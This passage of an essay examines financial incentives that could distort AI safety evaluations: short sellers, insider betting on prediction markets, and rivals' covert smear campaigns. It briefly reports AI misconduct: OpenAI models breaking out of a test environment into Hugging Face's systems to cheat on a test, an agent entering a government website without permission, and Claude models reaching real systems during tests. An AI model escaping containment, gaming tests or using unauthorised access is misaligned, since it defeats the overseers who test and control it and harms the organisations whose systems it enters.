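On 13 March 2018, CTS-Labs, a little-known Israeli security company, announced 13 flaws in processors made by the American chip company AMD. It had given AMD less than a day's notice. Viceroy Research, a short-selling firm, published a report that day arguing that the flaws would bankrupt AMD and that AMD's shares were worth nothing.

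AMD's share price barely moved, even though the flaws were real. CTS-Labs had paid another security firm, Trail of Bits, to check them before publication, and Trail of Bits confirmed that the attacks worked. AMD confirmed the flaws about a week later and promised fixes through routine firmware updates.

The most likely reason is that an attacker needed administrator rights before using any of the flaws. Somebody with those rights can already read files and install software. The flaws made such an intruder harder to detect and remove, which matters to a company that runs thousands of servers, but they did not give anyone initial access. With a cheap fix on the way, few customers had reason to cancel an order. St. Jude's investors had more to worry about because a regulator could have restricted sales and a buyer could have withdrawn.

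Viceroy's forecast probably hurt its own trade. Anyone who knew that ordinary updates could deal with the flaws could see that they would not destroy AMD, and the extreme claim drew attention to Viceroy's motive. CTS-Labs also drew attention to its own motive by including a disclaimer that it might have a financial interest in the shares of firms it reported on. Much of the early coverage was about Viceroy and CTS-Labs.

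An AI developer could face a similar accusation. Suppose a security firm shows that a model will help with a cyberattack after being retrained on a few hundred examples. If the developer never lets outsiders retrain or download the model, an attacker would first have to steal it. The finding might be correct and worth publishing but have almost no effect on what customers pay. The effect might be much larger if an ordinary user could get the same help by rephrasing a question.

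### How often short sellers are right

In *Short and Distort* (2020), Columbia University law professor Joshua Mitts studied 1,720 attacks on medium-sized and large listed companies, published by pseudonymous authors between 2010 and 2017. Share prices fell after publication and then sharply recovered. Mitts attributed the pattern mainly to manipulative options trading by the authors, and estimated the total mispricing at more than $20.1 billion.

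Mitts also compared the authors' writing styles to identify names that belonged to the same person. Some authors earned investors' trust under one name, lost it, and then returned under another. Reputation models usually rule this out, because an opportunist who can discard a damaged name loses very little by being found out.

The total averages about $11.7 million per attack, or roughly 0.6 per cent of the value of a $2 billion company. A trader with short-dated options can make good money from a movement that small, while most shareholders never notice it.

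A price can reverse even when the accusation was true. St. Jude's shares recovered more than half of their initial fall within days, largely because the company denied flaws that it later had to fix. Investors may also overreact to a true report and then correct themselves. Across the whole sample, manipulation explains Mitts's results better than either of these possibilities, especially given the options trading and the name changes, but the results cannot settle an individual case.

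Jonathan Karpoff and Xiaoxia Lou reached a more favourable view of short sellers in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (2010). They found that, at companies that had misrepresented their accounts, short positions grew steadily over the 19 months before the misconduct became public, and grew more where the misconduct was worse. Misconduct also tended to be discovered faster when there was more short selling, and short selling limited how far false accounts inflated the share price.

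These results are compatible because Mitts sampled accusers who were hiding their names, while Karpoff and Lou sampled companies that had done something wrong. Neither study gives the share of all published accusations that are true, which is the figure an insurer or customer would most like to have.

Short sellers can be very good at detecting fraud even if most of the companies they bet against are honest. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 companies are committing fraud, and short sellers bet heavily against 80 per cent of the fraudulent ones and 10 per cent of the honest ones. They would be betting against 40 fraudulent companies and 95 honest ones, so only about 30 per cent of their targets would be frauds.

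The evidence on fraud also applies only partly to safety. Short sellers who doubt a company's accounts can check them against tax filings and with suppliers and customers. To check an AI model's safety, they may have to run the tests themselves, and a result can depend on the exact wording of a prompt or on a safeguard that the developer changed the week before. An accusation deserves more weight if the accuser uses a real name and publishes the full method along with the result.

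### Where US law draws the line

American securities law forbids lying about important facts to move a share price. It also forbids half-truths, statements that mislead by leaving something out. It is usually lawful to say that a company is overvalued and to bet on that opinion, even if it turns out to be wrong. A speaker risks liability by stating an opinion they don't believe, inventing the facts behind it, or misleading people about their own trades.

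The case against Andrew Left depended on the last of these. A jury convicted him on 13 of 17 counts on 1 June 2026. According to the Justice Department, Left made more than $21 million from the scheme and boasted that it was like "taking candy from a baby". *DOJ Secures Securities Fraud Verdict Against Short Seller* (Anders, Flodr and Holt, 2026) summarises the allegation that Left often closed positions well short of the target prices Citron had published, while telling the public he stood behind those targets. In one instance, according to the Justice Department, he made a misleading statement about a position after closing most of it earlier that day.

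Prosecutors also alleged that Left hid payments from hedge funds that traded alongside Citron's reports, and that he lied to federal agents. These allegations make the case less applicable to short sellers in general. A short seller who trades quickly but is open about it, and takes no secret payments, is in a stronger position than Left was.

Left's lawyers argued that his reports contained no false statements, and that forcing a commentator to disclose trading plans was compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. They also argued that readers had lost no property, since they received the shares they paid for. Fenwick explains that the government relied on a 2023 ruling in *SEC v. Gallagher*, in which a court held that someone who publicly recommends shares has a duty to tell the whole truth. Hiding a plan to trade the other way then makes the recommendation a half-truth. The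 trial judge rejected Left's arguments.

An appeal is likely to focus on how the judge explained half-truths to the jury. The instruction drew on a Supreme Court case in which investors had sued the company Omnicare over statements in its registration documents. Block told Institutional Investor that this was the wrong model because Citron had issued no shares and owed its readers no such duty. As of late August, Left was awaiting sentencing on the 31st and intended to appeal afterwards. Some investors in short-selling funds were waiting for the result before committing more money.

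The verdict may discourage honest critics too. Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, predicted in Bloomberg Government's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* that the verdict would scare short sellers "into silence". His prediction seems too strong, since firms have mostly responded by changing their disclaimers. After Left's indictment, Kerrisdale Capital, another short-selling firm, told readers to assume that it had shorted many shares just before publishing and would buy many back just afterwards. Such a warning takes almost no effort to write, and it gives readers more information than Left's readers had.

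CTS-Labs's 2018 disclaimer looks riskier after the verdict. Its statement that CTS-Labs might have an interest in the shares resembles the vague wording that prosecutors attacked in Left's case. The comparison is limited, because CTS-Labs published security research and Left recommended trades. A firm that publishes AI safety test results without a target price or advice to sell could argue that the duty in *Gallagher* does not apply to it. A court might not accept that argument if the firm had already arranged to close a short position the same afternoon.

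A company that thinks an accusation is false can bring its own lawsuit. St. Jude did so less than two weeks after the report, but four months later the FDA confirmed flaws that the company had called untrue. An AI developer would be wise to rerun a disputed test before suing over the result, in case its critics are right.

### Short reports on AI companies

Two of the best-known short reports on AI companies were mostly about the companies' finances. In August 2024 Hindenburg Research, a short-selling firm that has since closed, published a report on iLearningEngines, which sold AI software for workplace training. Hindenburg alleged that almost all the company's revenue came through an undisclosed related party, and that much of that revenue was probably fake. The shares lost about half their value in a day, and the company filed for bankruptcy that December. A company with the revenue iLearningEngines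 reported should have been able to survive a critical report, although the bankruptcy does not prove every allegation and the fall in the share price may have hastened it.

In the same week Hindenburg accused Super Micro Computer, which builds servers for AI data centres, of manipulating its accounts. The company delayed its annual report the next day, and its auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned in October, saying it could no longer rely on what management told it. A committee set up by the board then said it had found no evidence of misconduct by management. When Super Micro finally filed its accounts in February 2025, it disclosed weaknesses in its financial controls, so Hindenburg was right that something was wrong with how the company kept its books. But Hindenburg's central accusation, that the company had manipulated its accounts, did not lead it to restate earlier results.

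Grizzly Research, another short-selling firm, challenged technical claims by Pony.ai, a Chinese company that runs driverless taxis. Such accusations are harder to resolve than accusations of false accounting, because the best evidence about driving software is the record of trips, crashes and human interventions, and the company holds most of it. An outside auditor must check a company's accounts every year and has a fair chance of catching a false figure, although Wirecard's auditors missed one for years. Most technical claims about AI don't get a comparable routine check.

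This helps explain why short sellers have preferred to attack AI companies' accounts. A missing customer is easy for investors to understand and directly reduces what the company is worth. A weak safety test is harder to understand and doesn't directly reduce the company's value, unless it threatens a contract, a product launch or a regulator's approval.

### The first big AI developer that traders can short directly

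Anthropic's listing on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 gave traders a more direct way to bet against AI. They could already bet against companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, but those companies earn money from many other things, so a doubt about one model's safety would hardly affect their share prices. In *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, Constantin (2026) calls Anthropic the first big listed company whose business is purely AI. The company raised a total of $107.3 billion, the largest listing on record.

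A newly listed company can be hard to short. Employees and early investors usually have to hold their shares for some months, which leaves fewer for traders to borrow and can make borrowing expensive. Borrowing tends to get easier once index funds own the stock, because many of them lend shares for a fee. MSCI, which compiles widely used share indexes, was to add Anthropic at the end of November, according to *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026).

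The company's size also allows a larger bet. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion in late November, so the $50 million position in the earlier payoff example would be a tiny fraction of its shares. If a trader held ten times as much and nothing else in the example changed, the expected gain would rise more than tenfold, from $0.75 million to $12 million, because the research would cost the same. The penalty would probably be larger too, but it would have to be very large to cancel that increase.

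Anthropic's first week of trading was a poor test of whether safety accusations move its shares. On 18 November, a group of scientists signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". Anthropic set its offer price at $83 the same day, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and the shares opened the next morning at $111.50. Investors may have thought the accusation was false, or that it was true but would not affect profits. They may also have already known the signatories' views and so learned little from the statement.

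By 24 November the shares had fallen to $82.78, about 26 per cent below their opening price. Dina reports explanations unrelated to a failed safety test: a wider sell-off in technology shares, worries about data-centre construction, and an offer price that one fund manager thought too high. In a market like that, a short seller could publish a baseless safety report and, if the shares then fell 5 per cent for other reasons, claim that it had convinced investors. Estimating the report's effect would require comparing Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies over the same hours.

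Safety warnings can move AI shares when they come from credible sources. On 14 September 2026, AI-linked shares in Asia fell sharply after the heads of leading AI companies warned that development had to slow down to prevent threats to humanity, according to Reuters' *AI-linked Asian stocks slump after top lab CEOs call for slowing down* (2026). The warning was about the technology in general, but it bore directly on future spending, since a slowdown could mean fewer orders for chips. It also appeared to come from people with a great deal to lose from slower development, which would have made it more believable than the same words from a short seller.

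Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the American housing market before 2008, disputed that the warnings were against the speakers' interests. IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Blasts OpenAI and Anthropic Chiefs Over Doomsday Talk* (2026) reports his argument that talk of catastrophe could help the leading companies against competitors and serve their plans to sell shares. OpenAI had just shelved a listing in 2026, while Anthropic was still preparing for one. A slowdown that applied to everyone could protect the companies already in front. But the warnings immediately lowered the price of AI shares, shortly before Anthropic had to persuade investors to buy its own.

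Burry has also had a stake in the subject. In November 2025 his fund, Scion Asset Management, disclosed put options on Nvidia and on the data-analysis company Palantir. He ended the fund's registration with regulators that month, so the disclosure is too old to show reliably what he held the following September. Even with a current list of his holdings, his motive would be hard to determine. Someone betting against AI shares gains when a warning frightens investors, and would lose that gain by persuading them to ignore it. They might still profit in the long run by convincing investors that AI companies exaggerate how powerful their products are.

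As of early December 2026, no short seller appears to have published a report attacking a company over a discredited AI safety evaluation. This is only weak evidence that AI evaluations can withstand such an attack, because until November the two developers that outside evaluators had examined most closely, Anthropic and OpenAI, had no listed shares to short, and OpenAI still has none.

A campaign like the one against St. Jude would be possible against Anthropic now. A security firm could find a way around a model's safeguards, sell the finding to a fund for a share of the profits, and let the fund publish it without warning Anthropic. Anthropic might answer that it had changed the model since the test, and an outside researcher might call the evidence inconclusive, and both could be telling the truth. The FDA had legal authority over St. Jude's product, so it could examine the company's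 internal procedures and issue a public finding. The British and American governments' AI evaluators have no comparable power over a model, so investors would have to rely on whatever Anthropic chose to show its own evaluators and let them publish.

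## Insiders and prediction markets: betting on unpublished results

Unlike a short seller, who needs investors to believe an accusation, someone who has seen an unpublished evaluation result can bet on it and say nothing, because the developer or the evaluator will announce the result anyway. These insiders include staff at both organisations, their lawyers, and anyone who receives an early draft.

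An insider's profit depends on what they trade. If one of Anthropic's models had failed an important safety test, and the company's shares were going to fall by 5 per cent when the news came out, an insider who shorted $20,000 of the shares would make $1,000. If the insider bought $20,000 of put options instead, and the fall tripled their value, the profit would be $40,000. A prediction market might offer a contract that costs 20 cents and pays $1 if Anthropic reports a failed test that month. The insider could make $80,000 by spending $20,000 on 100,000 of these contracts, if other traders were willing to sell that many.

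Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, call these bets event contracts and explain that American commodities law covers them when they trade on an exchange regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Event contracts suit an insider better than shares do, because a share price can rise on the day of bad news for unrelated reasons, while a contract's payout depends only on the event. Traders can also use them to bet on companies without listed shares, such as OpenAI.

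### A bet on the top-ranked model

Kalshi, one of the two largest prediction markets, sells contracts on which AI model will rank first on Arena, a public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. Users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Under the terms in Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, each contract names one model and pays $1 if that model ranks first at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a set date. A buyer who pays 60 cents gains 40 cents if the model wins and loses 60 cents if it doesn't, so before fees the buyer can expect a profit only if the model's chance of winning is above 60 per cent.

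In August 2026, a similar weekly contract on the brokerage app Robinhood priced Claude at 98 cents and Google's Gemini at 1 cent (Robinhood, *Best AI this week*, 2026). A trader who spent $98 on Claude would have made $2 if it finished first. Someone who knew that Google was about to release a model strong enough to take first place could have spent $98 on Gemini and collected $9,800.

The contract ranks models by Arena's Rank (UB), which is one plus the number of models that score higher with no overlap in margins of error. Several models can therefore share first place, in which case the highest score wins. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) lists the top scores on 24 November as 1,539 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 1,528 for Gemini 4 Argon. On Arena's scale, that 11-point lead means that users would prefer Carbon in only about 51.6 per cent of direct comparisons,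 leaving ties aside, but a lead that small can decide the whole payout.

Polymarket, Kalshi's main competitor, lets people bet on the company instead of the model, and far more money goes into those contracts. The table below draws on DeFi Rate for the rankings, The Information for the bets on a model release, and the market tracker Struct for the other bets (*AI model scores 90% on FrontierMath benchmark in 2025* and *Will any OpenAI GPT model score at least 70%*).

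| Contract | Who or what decides it | Amount traded |
|---|---|---|
| Company with the best model, December 2025 (Polymarket) | Arena | $36.3 million |
| Company with the best model, October 2026 (Polymarket) | Arena | $4.2 million |
| Top named model, October 2026 (Kalshi) | Arena | $97,000 |
| Release of a new OpenAI model | OpenAI | Nearly $10 million |
| Return of Claude Fable 5 to US customers by 15 June 2026 | Anthropic's service | $213,000 |
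| Any model scoring 90 per cent on the FrontierMath test in 2025 | Epoch AI, a research group | $191,000 |
| An OpenAI model scoring 70 per cent on FrontierMath | Epoch AI | $6,942 |

These totals count a contract again each time someone resells it, so less money is at stake at the deadline. The smaller markets could not absorb the $20,000 bet in the first example. Contracts on safety findings are rarer still. In Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, people use play money to bet on METR's estimate of the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time.

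### Influencing the result

When a leaderboard decides a payout, some traders will gain if its ranking is wrong. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena had let a few large developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if nobody cheats. If 27 versions are equally good and random error typically moves each score by 5 points, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average, nearly all of Carbon's lead over Argon. Later votes should correct the error, but a contract depends on the ranking on one particular morning, and under Kalshi's terms, later revisions don't count.

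Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's users. In their experiment, training a model on such data more than doubled its success on a related test. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the leaderboard and so had an interest in the criticism. Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis, but the private testing did take place, and they defended it as useful to developers. Private testing also creates inside information, because a developer's staff may know that a new model will rank first before the public has heard of it.

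The people who run a test have the most direct influence over its result. Epoch AI decides how many attempts a model gets, how much computing power to allow, and when to post the score. An employee with a bet could favour one reasonable choice over another without falsifying anything. A score posted on 2 January instead of 30 December could turn a winning contract into a losing one. Kalshi's contract terms contain no separate ban on trading by Arena's staff, so any ban would have to come from Kalshi's general rulebook.

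Even when the published result is correct, traders may argue about whether it meets the contract's terms. Polymarket sends disputes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. A Wall Street Journal investigation linked more than 60 per cent of active voters to Polymarket accounts, according to AlienWP's *Polymarket and Kalshi Under Regulatory Scrutiny Over Trading and Dispute Resolution*. Some voters may therefore have bet on the outcomes they were judging, though having an account doesn't prove it.

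### The KPMG bets

The case closest to an AI evaluator's position involves KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms. On 27 August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that federal prosecutors and the CFTC were investigating a KPMG employee over possible trading on confidential information. In September the Journal described a group of Polymarket accounts that had bet on whether companies would beat their profit forecasts, and had done extremely well on companies that KPMG audited.

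InternetUA's *Ставки на Polymarket принесли азартному гравцю $22 тис* (2026) relays that 19 linked accounts won 41 of 42 bets on 18 companies, including Wells Fargo and Home Depot, and made about $22,000. KPMG answered that it had zero tolerance for trading on clients' confidential information.

A record of 41 wins in 42 bets is hard to interpret without knowing the prices paid, and it proves less than it seems to. If the accounts had paid a fair price of 90 cents for every contract, they would have had about a 7 per cent chance of doing at least that well by luck. At 75 cents, the chance drops to about one in 12,000, assuming the bets were independent. Anyone who searches thousands of accounts for suspicious patterns will also find a few that were just lucky.

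A comparison with other auditors' clients is stronger evidence. The Stochastic Parrot's *Roughly $22,000 of Near-Perfect Earnings Bets on KPMG's Audit Clients* (2026), a machine-written news digest, cites the data firm Bitquery's finding that the same traders bought 15 contracts on companies audited by KPMG's three main rivals, at an average price of 75 cents. At those prices, they would be expected to win 11.3, and they won 11. They beat the market only on KPMG's clients. However, Bitquery counted 19 wins in 21 KPMG markets, and nobody has reconciled that with the 41 wins in 42.

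As of 13 September, prosecutors had not charged any KPMG employee, and no report had tied the accounts to the person under investigation. ON360 relays reports that prosecutors could file a case in the autumn. The evidence makes a leak from KPMG plausible, but it doesn't show who leaked or who traded.

In *KPMG-Audited Companies are Trading Strangely on Polymarket*, eventwaves recalls that one trader noticed the pattern early but found it hard to believe that people with information worth millions would use it "to make a few bucks on Polymarket". An AI evaluator should not assume that small markets are harmless because insiders seem to have little to gain from them. A $22,000 profit is trivial to KPMG, but the suspicion may cost it far more, and a critic could use a similar case to attack every result an AI evaluator had published.

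### Bets by AI company employees

OpenAI has dismissed an employee over prediction-market bets. Its chief executive of applications, Fidji Simo, told staff that the person had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders do not know the evidence behind its conclusion.

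The financial data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions around OpenAI events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. The Information reported that four accounts made more than $13,000 in December 2025 by correctly betting on when OpenAI would release a new model, GPT-5.2. These patterns suggest leaks, but some of the traders may have guessed well or followed rumours.

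On 27 May 2026, prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that Spagnuolo saw confidential data on Google searches, risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket and made roughly $1.2 million, according to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. One contract was a bet on who would be the year's most-searched person on Google. Google's annual announcement decided the result, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026).

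The bets had nothing to do with AI, but an employee of an AI evaluator who bet on the evaluator's next report would be in much the same position. OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026) reports that Google confirmed Spagnuolo had used confidential marketing material to place bets and called this a serious breach of its policies. No court has found that the bets were a crime. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that his lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges, arguing that he was just gambling.

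None of these cases concerned an unpublished safety evaluation.

### What the law forbids

American securities law forbids people from using important confidential information to trade shares or options if doing so breaks a duty to whoever entrusted them with it. A METR employee who saw a bad result inside Anthropic and shorted the company's shares would probably break this rule, despite not working for Anthropic.

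The main provisions for event contracts are section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act and CFTC Regulation 180.1(a), which the CFTC has used against Spagnuolo, as LexBlog notes. Mondaq's *Betting on Trouble* describes them as the same framework as securities law. One important difference in practice is that commodities traders may generally use their own private information, as a farmer does when hedging a crop, so the case against an insider usually depends on a broken duty or some other deception.

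This may leave a gap for evaluators. Suppose an evaluation firm tests a public model through an ordinary customer account, without signing a confidentiality agreement, and then bets on its finding before publishing it. The firm might be using only its own information, as a short seller does with original research, whereas an employee who secretly made the same bet would be misusing the firm's information. The firm could still face a fraud claim if it then told people relying on its findings that it was independent.

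Government evaluators face an additional rule. The CFTC charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an American soldier, over bets on the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and included a separate count of insider trading by a government employee, according to Katten's *Classified Intel, Crypto and a Special Forces Sergeant* (2026). Van Dyke pleaded not guilty. The same rule could apply to a CAISSI official who bet on an unpublished test. How far American law reaches trading abroad is less clear, but lawyers quoted in Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* expect the case against Spagnuolo, who lives in Switzerland, to help settle the question.

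In March 2026, Polymarket banned trades based on insider tips and trades by people with "a position of authority" to affect an outcome, KEYT reports. That wording should cover an evaluator's employee who decides a score. Kalshi gave a five-year suspension and a $539.85 penalty to a congressional candidate who bought less than $100 of contracts on his own race, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *CFTC and Kalshi Announce Enforcement Actions Targeting Prediction Markets*. But these companies can enforce such rules only if they know their traders' identities and occupations.

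### Trading rules for evaluators

Even a lawful bet by a staff member would give critics a fair reason to doubt an evaluator's results, so the evaluator can't rely on prosecutors to protect its reputation. The simplest protection is to ban anyone who can see unpublished results from trading the shares or options of AI developers, or event contracts on AI releases, rankings, test scores or incidents. The ban should also cover rivals and major suppliers, because bad news about one developer can move their shares. It should forbid passing tips to relatives and friends.

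Blackout periods are a weaker alternative. Listed companies usually let most employees trade only in windows around their financial results, as Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* (2026) describes. This works because those results come out four times a year. An embedded evaluator may learn something important on any day, so there might never be a safe window. Announcing a special blackout could also reveal that something was wrong. Blackouts with dates fixed well in advance make more sense for staff who don't normally see evaluation results.

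Staff should also declare their holdings, including shares from earlier jobs at AI companies and any prediction-market accounts. Declarations won't stop someone willing to lie, but a person who hides an account can't later claim they didn't understand the rule.

Logging who opens each draft, and when, would help an evaluator investigate suspicious bets. A log is most useful when few people have access. Google's tool was open to all its employees, so a list of everyone able to use it would barely have narrowed the search. If only eight people had opened a draft before a suspicious bet, an evaluator could question them all and might clear most of them quickly. Publishing results soon after they are final would also leave less time to trade on them.

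Britain's Civil Service Management Code forbids officials, including those at AISI, to use information from their work for private financial gain, and US federal ethics rules place a similar limit on CAISI's staff. These rules do not cover private evaluators such as METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could adopt a common trading rule alongside AEF-1, a broader standard for independent evaluation. Until they do, customers and insurers who rely on their findings should ask to see each evaluator's trading policy and check that it mentions prediction markets, because a policy written only for shares would not cover a bet on OpenAI's next test score.

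## Rival companies

An AI developer whose models do well in safety tests gains by showing that a competitor's safety claim is false, but only while customers trust safety tests in general. If a developer's models do badly, it gains more when customers stop believing any tests and so can't tell safe models from unsafe ones.

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how a market goes wrong when buyers can't judge quality. People selling used cars know which ones are lemons (bad cars), but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that suits the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average car on sale gets worse, buyers offer even less, and in the extreme case trade stops.

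Suppose customers would pay $100 a year per user for a model from a careful developer and $60 for one from a careless developer. The careful developer spends $70 per user, including $20 on safety work. The careless one skips that work and spends $50.

| What customers believe | Price, careful | Price, careless | Profit, careful | Profit, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits are reliable | $100 | $60 | $30 | $10 |
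| Audits are worthless, and half of developers are careful | $80 | $80 | $10 | $30 |
| Audits are worthless, and a fifth of developers are careful | $68 | $68 | −$2 | $18 |

When customers stop believing audits, the careless developer's profit triples, though its product is no better. The gain may not last, because careful developers can now save $20 per user by dropping their safety work without customers noticing. If they all do so, the price falls to $60 and the careless developer's profit returns to $10. But a few years of higher profit may be enough for a company trying to raise money.

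A campaign can have this effect without destroying trust in audits. Passing an audit is worth $40 per user if customers go from being certain that a developer is careless to being certain that it is careful. If passing only raises their confidence that the developer is careful from 30 to 70 per cent, it is worth $16 per user, which is less than the safety work costs.

Akerlof pointed out that guarantees can keep a market like this going. A careful developer could promise to compensate customers for harm its model causes, a promise that would cost a careless developer far more. But it protects customers only against losses that they can trace to the model and that the developer can afford to pay.

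### Two covert campaigns

In 2011 Facebook hired Burson-Marsteller, a large public relations firm, to get journalists to criticise Social Circle, a Google feature that drew on people's connections on other websites. John Mercurio, who worked for the firm, emailed Chris Soghoian, a blogger and doctoral student. According to Salon (2011), the firm offered to help write an opinion piece and promised it could get the piece into outlets like the Washington Post, Politico and the Huffington Post. The Independent's *Facebook caught out as smear campaign against Google exposed* quotes Mercurio's warning that Google was broadcasting Americans' "deeply personal lives" every minute of every day.

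Soghoian asked who was paying for this. When Mercurio wouldn't name the client, Soghoian posted the emails online. Another Burson employee had meanwhile offered USA Today a story critical of Google, but the pitch proved largely untrue, according to Techdirt's *Facebook Caught Hiring PR Firm To Smear And Attack Google* (2011). The press ended up writing about Burson instead of Google. Most people guessed the client was Microsoft, and some suspected Apple, until Dan Lyons of the Daily Beast confronted Facebook with evidence and the company admitted it was the client.

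Facebook denied having authorised a smear campaign. In a statement quoted by Good Morning America, it said it had wanted "third parties to verify" that people disliked Google's use of their information, and conceded that it should have been open about this. That description is generous, since a paid firm was offering to help write the articles. Google had settled federal charges over another product, Buzz, only weeks earlier, so its privacy record did deserve criticism, but Facebook could have made that case under its own name.

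Facebook's parent company, Meta, paid Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, to damage the video app TikTok's reputation. The Washington Post revealed the campaign in March 2022 after obtaining the firm's internal emails. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Facebook paid a GOP consulting firm to malign TikTok* (2022) describes the campaign's opinion pieces and letters to the editor in major regional newspapers. Letters critical of TikTok ran in the Denver Post and the Des Moines Register. The firm's operatives did not disclose their client, according to TheWrap's *Facebook Paid Right-Leaning Consulting Firm to Stoke Public Fears About Rival TikTok*.

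Targeted Victory also drew local reporters' attention to a "Slap a Teacher" challenge supposedly spreading on TikTok, citing a news report from Hawaii. No such challenge existed on TikTok. Other alarming trends that the firm blamed on TikTok had started on Facebook. Slashdot's *Facebook Paid GOP Firm To Malign TikTok* quotes an email in which a director wrote that Meta was "the current punching bag" but that TikTok was "the real threat". The firm also encouraged its staff to use TikTok to deflect attention from Meta's privacy and antitrust troubles. TikTok said it was deeply concerned about the false stories, and Meta said that all platforms, including TikTok, should face scrutiny.

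The wider worry about TikTok had some basis. That December its owner, ByteDance, admitted that employees had improperly looked at journalists' data. Exposing a campaign's invented stories about a company therefore doesn't prove that the company has no real faults.

Both campaigns came to light through emails. Journalists checked some of the claims, but they couldn't tell from a false claim who had paid for it. Soghoian's refusal ended the 2011 campaign quickly, whereas Targeted Victory was already promoting the teacher story in October 2021, five months before the Post's report. These two cases can't show how common the practice is, because campaigns that nobody leaked or refused to join would be missing from the record. An AI researcher offered help with an article criticising an evaluator should ask who is paying, as Soghoian did, before reading the evidence.

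### Domyn and Mistral

Rivals of OpenAI and Anthropic have accused them openly. In *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety* (VandeHei, 2026), Uljan Sharka, founder and chief executive of the European AI company Domyn, calls the two companies' safety warnings "a big lie". He argues that the technology has stopped improving and that the companies train their models to behave alarmingly so that they look autonomous. He says talk of doom raises the companies' valuations before they list their shares and gives them time to build products that match their promises.

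Sharka's evidence is his own experience building AI systems, which he calls "digital books" that do what people tell them. OpenAI and Anthropic answered that their fears came from private tests and from models he had never seen. Domyn, which the European Union chose to build an open-source frontier model, sells AI systems that customers own and control. Domyn would gain if customers decided that the American companies' most advanced models were largely hype.

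The claim that progress had stopped was wrong. Two months earlier, two OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a test (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). Nobody had told them to do that, so the incident also counts against the idea of digital books.

A weaker version of Sharka's objection, that researchers design some of their most frightening tests to produce frightening results, deserves an answer. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic and five other developers. They say openly that they went looking for failures and often tailored scenarios to the models. Such tests can show that a model is capable of a kind of misbehaviour, but not how often it would misbehave in ordinary use.

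The companies' reply also has a weakness, because it relies on private evidence that most people can't check. METR and Apollo can partly check it because they have seen some of the unreleased models. If customers came to think that all alarming results were staged, they would also ignore a bad result for Domyn's own models. Sharka's accusation therefore has much the same effect as an attack on testing as a whole, whether or not he intends it.

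The day after the Domyn interview appeared, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, told CNBC that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mensch said AI agents with many tools can do things nobody expects, so companies need systems to contain them. Mistral supplies its customers with systems for monitoring their agents.

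Mistral also presents itself as Europe's alternative to the American companies. Slashdot's *Mistral CEO Says US AI Safety Debate Masks Competitors' 'Negligence'* (2026) reports that it had raised €3 billion that month, in a round led by Samsung, and had no plans to slow the development of its models. Nolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, notes that the company's pitch already looked more appealing after Washington cut off access to a leading American model, although Mistral was still behind the leaders and relied on American technology.

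Mensch had better evidence than Sharka. In September an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website without permission. In July Anthropic had publicly described three cases in which Claude models reached the internet during a test and got into organisations' real systems. The charge of negligence is therefore plausible, but the cases don't show that the companies started a debate about safety to hide these failures. A company trying to hide its negligence would have been unlikely to publicise such cases, as Anthropic did, or to cancel a release because the model fell short of its safety standards, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra the day before Mensch spoke.

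Mistral's own record is mixed. It released an early model, Mistral 7B, without any moderation, and the model would give detailed bomb-making instructions. Mensch told Sifted that this "was not a mistake", since whoever builds an application should be responsible for its safety. The *AI Safety Index* also gave Mistral and three other developers an F for risk assessment. Customers therefore have reason to ask Mistral for test results too, though these facts don't refute what Mensch said about OpenAI and Anthropic.

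Sharka and Mensch both profit if customers leave the American companies, but their arguments conflict. Sharka believes AI systems do what people tell them, while Mensch is selling protection against systems that don't. It would be a mistake for a customer to treat their criticisms as two independent pieces of evidence against OpenAI, because one of them must be wrong on this point.

### Letting competitors do the testing

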